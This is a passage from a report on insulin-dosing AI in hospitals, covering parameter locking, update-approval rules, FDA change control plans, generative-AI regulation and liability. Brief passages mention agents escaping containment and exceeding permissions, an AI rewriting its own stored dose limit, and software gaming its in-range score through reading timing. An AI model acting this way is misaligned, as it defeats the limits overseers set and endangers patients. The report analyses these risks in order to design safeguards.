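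Comparing old and new versions is harder too. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, all FDA scientists, explain how to tell whether an updated model has improved or has only met easier patients. They run the old and new models on the same current data:

learning = new model's score on current data − old model's score on current data.

Suppose the old model scored 0.6 last year and the new one scores 0.8 this year. If the old model would also have scored 0.8 on this year's patients, the update did not improve the score. This can be checked for X-rays, because both models can read the same image. Comparing stop thresholds this way has the same problem as replaying old cases, because each patient's drip follows only one threshold.

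The unit could instead run a clinical trial, assigning patients to one threshold or the other at random. Suppose 10% of patients have a reading below 70 at the lower threshold and 8% do at the higher one. To detect this difference reliably, the unit would need about 3,200 patients in each group (80% power at the 5% level). If it treats 1,000 patients a year with insulin drips, the trial would take more than six years. Software that adjusted the threshold every month would therefore be responding mostly to chance.

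### Devices that already adjust insulin

Automated insulin delivery is the strongest practical argument for letting software adjust treatment. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings to control an insulin pump the patient wears. Most users have type 1 diabetes and live at home.

Omnipod 5 is one such product. The FDA (2025) clearance letter describes it as a hybrid system, which can run in a manual mode or let the software control the insulin. Different people and programs control its values:

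| Value | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|
| Insulin delivered in the next few minutes | The software, from recent glucose readings |
| Estimate of the patient's daily insulin needs | The software, when the patient changes the pump |
| Glucose target | The patient or clinician, from the options offered |
| Activity feature, with a temporary target of 150 mg/dL | The patient, for exercise for example |
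| Settings for calculating mealtime doses | The patient or clinician |
| The targets on offer and the dosing rules | The manufacturer, in a new version |

The software changes the dose constantly and updates its estimate of the patient's needs, but it doesn't choose its own target. If the sensor sends no data for 20 minutes, according to Innolitics, the patient gets no more than the preprogrammed background rate, and full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives. Medtronic's program for preventing low glucose has no user interface of its own, so people manage its settings through the pump or an app, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

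The FDA created a device class for this kind of software, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, in December 2019. Devices in the class must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. The FDA (2022) order that wrote these controls into regulation requires manufacturers to provide clinical data from the device's intended users and show that they can use it safely. Treatment must remain safe if the sensor or pump loses contact, and the software must record its commands, alarms and faults. The software may normally work only with sensors and pumps that meet the FDA's requirements for connected use. The controls don't list which values the software may adjust by itself, so each manufacturer has to justify its own design.

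The trial results are good. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested Control-IQ, the first product in the class, in 168 people. Users' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 61% of the time before the trial and 71% during it. The comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump without this automation, stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

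Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but the trial was too small to prove that Control-IQ prevents it. The 112 people who used the system for six months provided 56 person-years of data. With no events in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per 100 people a year. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis.

Omnipod 5 had similar results in a three-month study of about 240 people, which Brown and colleagues published in 2021. Time in range rose by 15.6 percentage points in children and 9.3 in adults. The researchers did not attribute the study's three cases of severe hypoglycaemia to a fault in the automated dosing. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants received.

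These devices are evidence for automatic dosing towards a target that a person has chosen. They provide little evidence on whether software should choose the target, because neither product's software does. A hospital drip also differs from these devices because the insulin goes straight into a vein and acts faster, readings may be up to two hours apart, and a sedated patient can't report feeling shaky or eat something sweet.

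### How small losses add up

A long series of updates can make a system much worse even when each update passes a sensible test. Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A new drug may be accepted because it is at most slightly worse than the current one. If the next drug then has to meet the same test against that new drug, standards can fall a little each time.

Suppose the insulin unit's dosing software keeps patients in range 70% of the time. Each month the vendor may release an update if it is no more than *d* = 2 percentage points worse than the version before. Some margin is necessary, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. After *k* updates, the worst possible result is

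70 − *k* × *d*.

If each update lowers time in range by the full margin of 2 percentage points, 12 updates will reduce it from 70% to 46%, even though every update passes. If each update loses only half the margin, time in range still falls to 58%.

The simplest protection is to compare each update with the original version, which keeps time in range at or above 68% as long as the tests are accurate. But if the first five updates raise time in range to 80%, the sixth could drop it to 68% and still pass. Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevents this, because the sixth would then have to reach at least 78%.

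The tests themselves also make mistakes. If each has a 5% chance of passing an update that is too much worse, and all 12 updates are that bad, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

To keep the total chance at 5%, the unit could allow each test only a twelfth of that, about 0.4%. Each test would then need roughly twice as many patients to have the same chance of detecting a good update.

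*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated these rules for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 percentage points. In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Every two updates therefore left both measures 1.25 points lower, although each update seemed a fair trade on its own. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version.

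| Rule for accepting updates | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version and limit total errors | 0.778 | 0.799 |

The strictest rule did well in both simulations. Comparing only with the latest version failed in the first, and comparing only with the original gave up much of the improvement in the second.

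Feng and colleagues limit total errors with an allowance for mistakes. Each test uses part of the allowance, which is restored after a set time. In these simulations, the rule permitted an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of about 15 steps, which could still add up to two or three over 200 steps. An allowance that was never restored would give stronger protection, but too little would soon remain to approve anything.

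When the updates are good, the strict rule performs worse than accepting them all. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 under the strict rule, 0.790 when the software accepted everything, and 0.682 when it kept the original version. Even slow approval was therefore much better than never updating.

The bigger weakness is change over time. When Feng and colleagues made the better version depend on when it was tested, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), acknowledges that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep the same pattern throughout. This is a problem because changing patients and practices are the main reason to update.

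*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) introduces a newer method and proves that it limits lifetime risk for AI systems that carry out statistical analyses, however many updates anyone proposes. One version checks every path the AI is allowed to take, so the limit holds whichever path a later model chooses. The insulin unit could likewise test every threshold from 70 to 100 before letting software choose among them. But the method relies on repeated simulation, and simulated patients may not respond to insulin as real ones do.

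Feng and colleagues studied software that informs doctors and excluded software that treats patients. They suggest that experts could review a system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. I think there is too little evidence to use that arrangement for a drip that can kill within hours, unless a person checks each change.

### Choosing which values may move

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Before letting software adjust a parameter, a hospital can similarly ask whether staff could undo a bad change, how soon they would notice the harm, how bad the worst error would be, and whether the system could improve its own score by changing the value.

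For the insulin protocol, the answers are:

| | Target range (140 to 180) | Stop threshold (70) | Maximum rate (8 units an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo a bad change? | They can restore the range, but not reverse extra deaths | Yes, if they treat the low glucose in time | Yes, if they treat the low glucose in time |
| How soon would harm show? | High or low readings within hours, extra deaths only in large trials | Often within an hour or two | Within hours, but only in patients who reach the maximum |
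| What is the worst error? | More deaths across the unit | Insulin continues during severe hypoglycaemia | A false high reading leads to a fatal dose |
| Could the system gain by moving it? | Yes, a wider range raises the score directly | Yes, a lower threshold may mean fewer rebounds above 180 | Yes, a higher maximum brings stubborn glucose down faster |
| Who may change it? | People only | People only | People only, except for temporary reductions for one patient |

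The case for locking is clearest for the target range, because the software is scored against it and the harm from a bad target, such as 80 to 110 mg/dL, may show up only in large trials.

A hospital would gain little by letting software raise the stop threshold but never lower it, even though this threshold gives faster feedback and raising it is usually safer than lowering it. If glucose is falling fast, the AI can already propose a rate of zero at 85 mg/dL, and the limit check will accept it. The threshold can stay at 70, the point where the drip must stop whatever the AI proposes. Stopping early for one patient is a dosing decision, and unlike a new threshold, it ends with the next reading.

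Of the three parameters, I think limited self-adjustment makes sense only for the maximum rate. Suppose a patient's glucose falls to 65. A fixed rule, separate from the AI, could lower that patient's maximum from 8 to 4 units an hour for the next six hours. This would protect the patient if the AI restarted the insulin too quickly. The worst likely result is high glucose for a few hours, which the next readings would show. A doctor could restore the maximum sooner, but the AI should not be able to.

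The reduction needs an end date and a lower limit, because cautious changes can also add up. If software cut the whole unit's maximum by 10% after each low reading and never restored it, five low readings would take it from 8 to 4.7 units an hour. Patients with severe insulin resistance would then be undertreated because of other patients' low readings. The committee should therefore lock the rule's own numbers, including the 4 units and the six hours.

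The time between glucose readings is a better candidate for self-adjustment than any of these three. Software could shorten it from an hour to 30 minutes when glucose is falling. A bad decision would usually mean only an extra blood sample, and staff could reverse it at once. But if the software is scored on the share of readings in range, the timing of readings can change the score without any change in the patient's glucose. If six of a patient's 12 readings are in range, the score is 50%. Six extra readings taken while glucose is in range would raise it to 12 out of 18, or 67%. The vendor could prevent this by scoring the time spent in range instead.

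## What do regulators require when a clinical AI system changes?

Medical device regulators mostly deal with manufacturers, not hospitals. Suppose the FDA authorised the insulin software for stop thresholds from 70 to 100 mg/dL. If the unit's committee then raises its threshold from 70 to 80, the FDA normally plays no part because the product hasn't changed. Retraining the dosing model does change the product, so the vendor may need permission before releasing the retrained version.

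### The American route

The FDA has traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay much the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to apply again. For many devices this means a 510(k), an application showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is more demanding.

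Repeated applications are a poor fit for AI because developers expect to improve a model as data accumulate. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones and proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to authorise specified changes in advance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before any statute mentioned them.

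In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. FDA staff explained in a webinar on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025) that section 515C covers every type of device and that plans are optional.

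The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to Knobbe Martens, a law firm. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their impact. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law. The earlier edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), states that such a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

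### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the insulin vendor wants to retrain its dosing model once a year and to accept readings from a new type of glucose meter. Its plan might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | In the insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and the expected performance | Yearly retraining on new readings, and support for one type of meter |
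| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Time in range at most 1 percentage point below the cleared version, with no more readings below 70 |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | A meter that reads slightly high and a model that doses more aggressively could together cause lows |

The 2024 guidance recommends a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. "Improve dosing" would be too vague, because nobody could say in advance what would count as success. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites.

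The vendor also can't lower the pass mark after failing a test. The FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a new application, so the plan works rather like a locked parameter, with the regulator approving changes.

The developer of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already used a plan to update the device without a new application. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developer retrained the device, which was locked in the regulatory sense. The updated version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, and the developer also compared its performance in patient subgroups with that of the previous version. Using both comparisons gives some protection against bio-creep, the build-up of small permitted losses in performance.

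When a company seeks a 510(k) using a predicate that has a plan, Section 515C also requires it to compare its product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. This protection can lapse once the FDA clears the changed device in a later application, because that version can then become a predicate too.

### Automatic and manual changes

A plan should state whether software will make each change automatically or with human involvement. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but notes that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may do, but doesn't list the values that software may adjust. For the temporary reduction in one patient's maximum rate, the boundaries could be the floor of 4 units an hour and the six-hour time limit.

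The FDA calls a process "manual" if it has steps that need human input, action, review or decision-making. One engineer could seemingly meet this requirement by starting the retraining, reading the results and releasing the new model. Quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes, but a hospital that wants separation of duties at the vendor should ask how the approval works.

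### What falls outside a plan

A vendor can't use a plan to change the device's intended use. The FDA also expects that most changes to the indications for use, the patients and conditions a device is for, won't be suitable for a plan. If the insulin software is for adults in intensive care, the vendor couldn't use a plan to start selling it for children at home. The vendor might use one to improve performance for a subgroup already covered, such as adults with kidney failure, once it had enough data.

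Minor changes fall outside for the opposite reason. If a change wouldn't need a new application anyway, the manufacturer only has to document it in its quality system. The insulin unit could face all of these cases:

| Change | Who normally decides in the United States |
|---|---|
| The stop threshold goes from 70 to 80, within the range the product allows | The hospital |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | The vendor, which documents it |
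| The vendor retrains the model as its plan describes | The vendor, if the new model passes the agreed tests |
| The vendor retrains the model but skips one of the tests | Probably the FDA, through a new application |
| The vendor extends the product to children | The FDA, through a new application |

A plan can also cover treatment limits, as Glucommander's does for its intravenous target range. The plan authorises the vendor to offer a wider range, but a hospital doesn't have to use it, and an update should not change the unit's own range of 140 to 180.

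The hospital may still need to act when an update arrives. The FDA recommends using labelling to tell users that a device has a plan, what has changed and how the device now performs. The insulin unit could rerun its test cases whenever it receives such a notice, because an update that passed at the vendor's test sites may conflict with local drug codes or units of measurement.

### How many devices have a plan

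Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology and three in anaesthesiology. A later study in *JAMA Health Forum* also found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a "missed opportunity".

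A device without a plan isn't necessarily less safe, because its manufacturer has to return to the FDA for each significant change. This brings more scrutiny but can delay a useful correction. Some manufacturers may also not know what they will want to change in two years, and if they guess wrongly, the work they put into a plan is wasted.

### The international version

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators try to align their rules, published its final document on these plans. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) covers all medical device software, with or without AI. It uses nearly the same three parts as the FDA and limits changes to those within the original intended use. It creates no legal requirements, and some countries don't accept such plans.

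The IMDRF and the FDA both distinguish global changes, which a manufacturer makes in the same way on every device, from local changes, which differ between hospitals or patients. The insulin vendor makes a global change if it sends one retrained model to all ten of its hospitals. If it instead tunes the model separately to each hospital's patients, it makes ten local changes, and a good result at one hospital provides little evidence about the other nine.

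Local changes could help a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, but they also make faults harder to trace, since two hospitals running "version 6" may have different models. The IMDRF therefore suggests that manufacturers describe how they will deploy, monitor and document each local version, and how they will work with the hospital. It also asks them to consider how global and local changes interact. For example, one hospital's model may have learned to give less insulin because the hospital's meters read high. If the vendor then releases a global correction for those meters, the hospital would correct for the same fault twice, and its patients would get too little insulin.

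Where possible, the impact assessment should cover the cumulative effect of all changes. A manufacturer that tested each change only against the original device would miss the double correction.

The IMDRF acknowledges that plans take longer to prepare and are harder to review, and that countries differ on which changes need permission. One suggestion is to leave the plan out of the first application and submit it with the first change, when the manufacturer will have some experience of how the product behaves in use.

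### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Plans work best when a manufacturer can list its changes and test each one. Generative AI, which includes the language models that might propose drip rates, makes both harder, because it accepts almost any text and its answers vary. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate devices that contain such models. The paper sets no policy, is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

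The paper sketches a way to judge risk on two axes. One is what the software does, in four steps that Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. The other is how much harm could follow if somebody relies on a wrong output. With insulin, the first axis might run like this:

| Level of activity | What the insulin software does |
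|---|---|
| Non-directive | Displays the trend in a patient's glucose |
| Action-directing | Tells the nurse to raise the drip from 5 to 6 units an hour |
| Action-taking with supervision | Sets the drip to 6 while a clinician supervises and can step in |
| Fully autonomous | Sets the drip to 6 with nobody supervising |

The consequences can be severe at every level except perhaps the first. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA places advice on adjusting basal insulin high on the risk grid, even though the software only gives information. Wording doesn't lower the risk much. An instruction followed by "talk to your doctor" is still an instruction, and a conversation that starts with general information can become more directive.

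Covington points out that the paper doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the FDA's existing three risk classes. A vendor could place its insulin software on the grid and still not know what to submit.

### Changes to prompts and guardrails

The FDA recognises in the paper that a generative device can change without anyone retraining the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval strategy, guardrails (rules that restrict what the model may do) and the user interface among the parts that developers may update. The insulin unit needs to keep a similar set of parts under version control.

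The FDA is considering a range of controls for such changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer could use the tests a device passed before going on sale as a baseline and repeat them after each change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some changes, but Hall Render notes that many changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance.

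It would make more sense to choose the control for a change by what the change can affect than by its size. Changing one word in a prompt from "may" to "must" could alter thousands of doses, while redesigning a help page might alter none. The limit check still applies after a prompt changes, but no further check protects against a bad edit to the limit check itself, so edits to it should have the strictest control.

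In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc as a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a similar division in this product, with a language model handling the conversation and a deterministic protocol inside. Although this is only one clearance, it suggests that a fixed protocol can help a language model product get through the existing 510(k) route.

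### When somebody else updates the model

Many vendors will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company. That company can update the model for reasons unrelated to insulin, which changes the device even though its manufacturer did nothing. The FDA asks in the paper how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible responses. For example, a contract could require notice of every update and let the vendor stay on a fixed version until it finishes testing the new one.

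Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced updates. This is sensible, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the insulin model makes a serious error in 1% of cases, and an update doubles this to 2%. If the vendor tests a fresh sample of 1,000 cases each night, it should expect about 10 errors before the update and 20 after. An alarm triggered by 16 or more errors would catch the change on about 84% of nights. It would also go off on about one night in 20 when nothing had changed, and staff who see a false alarm every three weeks may stop investigating.

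The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a foundation model's developer could give the FDA confidential information about training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications. But the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and Hall Render stresses that each manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device is safe and effective.

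### Agents that act

The paper discusses AI agents separately. Some agents, such as those that only help with paperwork, may not be medical devices. Hall Render reports that an agent could be a medical device if it controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action, and an agent that sets an insulin pump does both.

The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. According to Innolitics, the tests the FDA is considering would check whether an agent plans within its safety limits, detects when a tool fails and stops for a human before an irreversible step. These are worth testing, but they measure how the agent behaves in a test. OpenAI's July agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them, so a regulator would also need to check whether the agent could alter its limits if it tried.

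### The comments

The paper drew more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because they consider the companies best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

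Business groups worry more about unpredictable rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. The Chamber doesn't want a product's position on the grid to automatically trigger a particular type of application. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around a category instead of reducing risk. It also argues that the FDA should consider whether safeguards stand between an output and a clinical decision. A vendor with a sound limit check would benefit from that approach, provided the FDA tested the check as well as the model.

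The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this and says it would save manufacturers money. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen, because the FDA has said similar things about other devices but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

How far regulators can rely on monitoring depends on how quickly harm shows and whether staff can reverse it. Monitoring could work for software that summarises a patient's glucose readings, since a clinician can often spot a bad summary and correct it. For a drip that can kill within hours, monitoring may reveal the fault only after it has injured a patient.

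### Decision support that is not a device

All of this applies only to software that counts as a medical device. US law excludes decision support that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
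- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets these conditions and relaxes one point that matters for protocols. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that recommends only that option, if the software meets the other conditions.

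Software that sets an insulin pump can't qualify, because it acts instead of supporting a professional's decision. A program that only suggests rates may not qualify either, if it analyses a continuous glucose signal or if the nurse can't see how it reached them. A program that shows the relevant lines of the hospital's protocol beside the patient's latest laboratory results would be more likely to qualify.

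If the software isn't a medical device, the FDA doesn't authorise changes to it, and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has no role. The vendor and the hospital control the changes. A vendor could alter an alert threshold overnight without breaking device law, though its contract with the hospital might forbid it. The hospital's own process for controlling changes matters most for this kind of software, because no regulator reviews them.

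A product's legal status can also change. Arnold & Porter note that the discussion paper leaves the decision-support policy unchanged, but that a conversational tool may begin with general information and become more directive. An update that replaces "the protocol suggests checking the rate" with "set the rate to 6" could therefore change the product's status.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in addition to the EU's medical device rules. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, as it almost certainly would for software that doses insulin. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to changes.

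Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. A nurse's ability to stop the insulin drip by hand would help meet this requirement. Article 14 doesn't require a second person to approve a new stop threshold.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The insulin limit that rises because doctors keep overriding it shows how such a loop can work.

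Article 43 is the closest European equivalent to a PCCP. It generally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the manufacturer's duties under the Act. Choosing a threshold from the vendor's options shouldn't count as a substantial modification, but replacing the vendor's dosing model with the hospital's own might.

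As adopted, the Act would have applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed that most of the duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

### The United Kingdom

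The UK is still developing its approach. In 2023 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guiding principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada, but these don't authorise any product. In October 2026 British and American officials were still discussing how to build frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. An English hospital that changes its insulin threshold must still follow the NHS clinical safety standards, whatever the MHRA decides about the product.

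### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI make a treatment decision. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax state rules for such trials. A state can't waive federal device law, so the agreement doesn't settle whether the FDA could regulate the software.

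The limits on the AI resemble locked parameters. It may renew an existing prescription for one of about 190 common medicines, but it may not start a new treatment. The pilot excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections, so it excludes injected insulin. Renewing a prescription repeats a choice a clinician has already made, so the AI has much less power than a system that adjusts a dose every hour.

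Physician review loosens in phases. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they reach the pharmacy. Later, doctors review renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy. Moving from one phase to the next is the most important change in the arrangement, because a doctor can then no longer stop a bad renewal in time. The company has a commercial interest in moving on, so under separation of duties somebody else would make that decision.

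If doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals, that would be reassuring but limited evidence. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 in the next 10,000 renewals. The errors might also cluster in patients who are rare among the first 250, such as those whose kidneys have recently begun to fail. If Doctronic replaced its model after the 250th renewal, the doctors would have checked a system that was no longer in use, so a careful agreement would restart the count after any such change.

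Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot on safety grounds and called on the state to suspend it. The dispute is partly about who should have authority over the system. The AI office can judge whether a trial follows its agreement, but the board's members are better placed to judge whether a renewal is safe. A hospital faces the same choice when it decides who signs a parameter file, and the insulin unit required both kinds of reviewer.

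## Who is liable when a parameter is wrong?

Liability law decides who pays after a patient is harmed. For example, a patient on the insulin unit has failing kidneys and so clears insulin slowly. The patient's glucose is 260 mg/dL for several hours, and the AI raises the drip step by step to 12 units an hour, although the maximum rate should have been set at 8. Glucose then drops fast between two hourly readings and is 28 mg/dL when a nurse next checks. The patient survives with brain damage.

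The patient can't sue the AI, which isn't a legal person and owns nothing. Whom the patient can sue depends on why the drip was able to reach 12. Under American law, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Why the drip reached 12 | Whom the patient could sue | Legal theory | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor shipped the software with a maximum of 12, and the hospital kept it | The vendor, and the hospital for not checking | Product defect, negligence | 12 was an unreasonably dangerous default |
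| The hospital's committee raised the maximum from 8 to 12 | The hospital, and perhaps the people who signed | Negligence | A careful hospital would not have approved 12 on that evidence |
| The unit treated 8 as a soft limit, and a doctor overrode the warning | The doctor, and often the hospital | Medical malpractice | A competent doctor would not have overridden it for this patient |
| The AI changed the stored maximum from 8 to 12 | The vendor, and the hospital if it gave the AI permission to write to the file | Product defect, negligence | A particular flaw let the AI make the change, and a safer design was available |

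In all four cases the patient must also prove that the higher maximum caused the injury.

### Negligence and product defect in the United States

Most American injury claims fall under state law, so the details vary by state. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury. When the defendant is a doctor, expert witnesses usually tell the court what other specialists would have done.

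A hospital can be liable in two ways. It is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, including a pharmacist who signs a parameter file, but it may not be liable for a doctor's override, because many American doctors are independent contractors. In some states the hospital also has duties of its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals must adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care. An insulin protocol is such a policy, so a patient there could argue that the hospital was negligent in setting the maximum at 12, even if every nurse followed the protocol.

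A patient can bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, arguing that the design was unsafe, that this copy of the product departed from the design, or that the warnings were inadequate. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports that in most states the patient must also show that a reasonable, safer design was possible and that the manufacturer could have foreseen the injury. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a tangible object.

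If the AI changed the limit, the obvious alternative design is one that locks it. A vendor that let its model write to the parameter file would have to explain why it didn't use file permissions and a separate limit check, especially if a competitor did. After OpenAI's agents exceeded their permissions in July 2026, the vendor would also struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

A doctor's override doesn't always free the vendor or the hospital from liability. Since nurses override most soft-limit alerts on smart pumps, a patient could argue that the maximum should have been a hard limit. But a hard limit can harm a patient who needs 15 units an hour, so a court would have to weigh both risks.

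Causation is often the hardest part of the claim. The usual test is whether a maximum of 8 units an hour would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose the only evidence is a study suggesting that this lower maximum would have prevented 40 of every 100 such injuries. Each of 100 injured patients could then show only a 40% chance that it would have prevented theirs, so all of them would lose, even though the wrong maximum injured 40 of them. If the figure were 60, all 100 could win. Some states soften this rule in malpractice cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

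The log from the limit check can replace some of these statistics with facts about one patient. It might show that the rate passed 8 at 1 a.m. and that glucose was 190 at 2 a.m. and 28 an hour later. An expert could then estimate how far glucose would have fallen if the rate had stayed at 8.

### When federal approval blocks a state claim

Federal law can stop a patient from suing a device manufacturer under state law, a rule called preemption. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The US Supreme Court has applied the statute differently to the FDA's two main routes to market.

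*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that failed and left Lora Lohr needing emergency surgery. The Court allowed the claims to go ahead because the pacemaker had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which focuses on equivalence to an existing device and not on safety. At the time, FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k), compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

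In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer generally couldn't change the design without permission. The US Supreme Court held that this approval imposed federal requirements specific to the device, so a jury could not use state injury law to require a different design or label. Patients may still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

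Suppose the insulin software had premarket approval with a default maximum of 12. A claim that the default should have been 8 would probably fail under *Riegel*. If the FDA had approved 8 and the vendor shipped 12 by mistake, the patient could argue that the vendor broke the federal requirement. A vendor that skipped a test in its authorised change plan might face a similar claim.

Insulin-dosing programs such as Glucommander and EndoTool went through the 510(k) process, so *Lohr* is the closer precedent and most claims could proceed. The vendor might still argue that a specific federal rule for its type of device conflicts with the patient's claim. This statute doesn't protect decision support that isn't a medical device.

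Preemption protects the manufacturer from claims about its design and labelling, but it generally doesn't protect the hospital that chose a setting or the doctor who overrode a warning. If the device had premarket approval, an injured patient may therefore be able to sue only the hospital and its staff, even if the vendor's default setting contributed to the injury.

### What courts have decided about software

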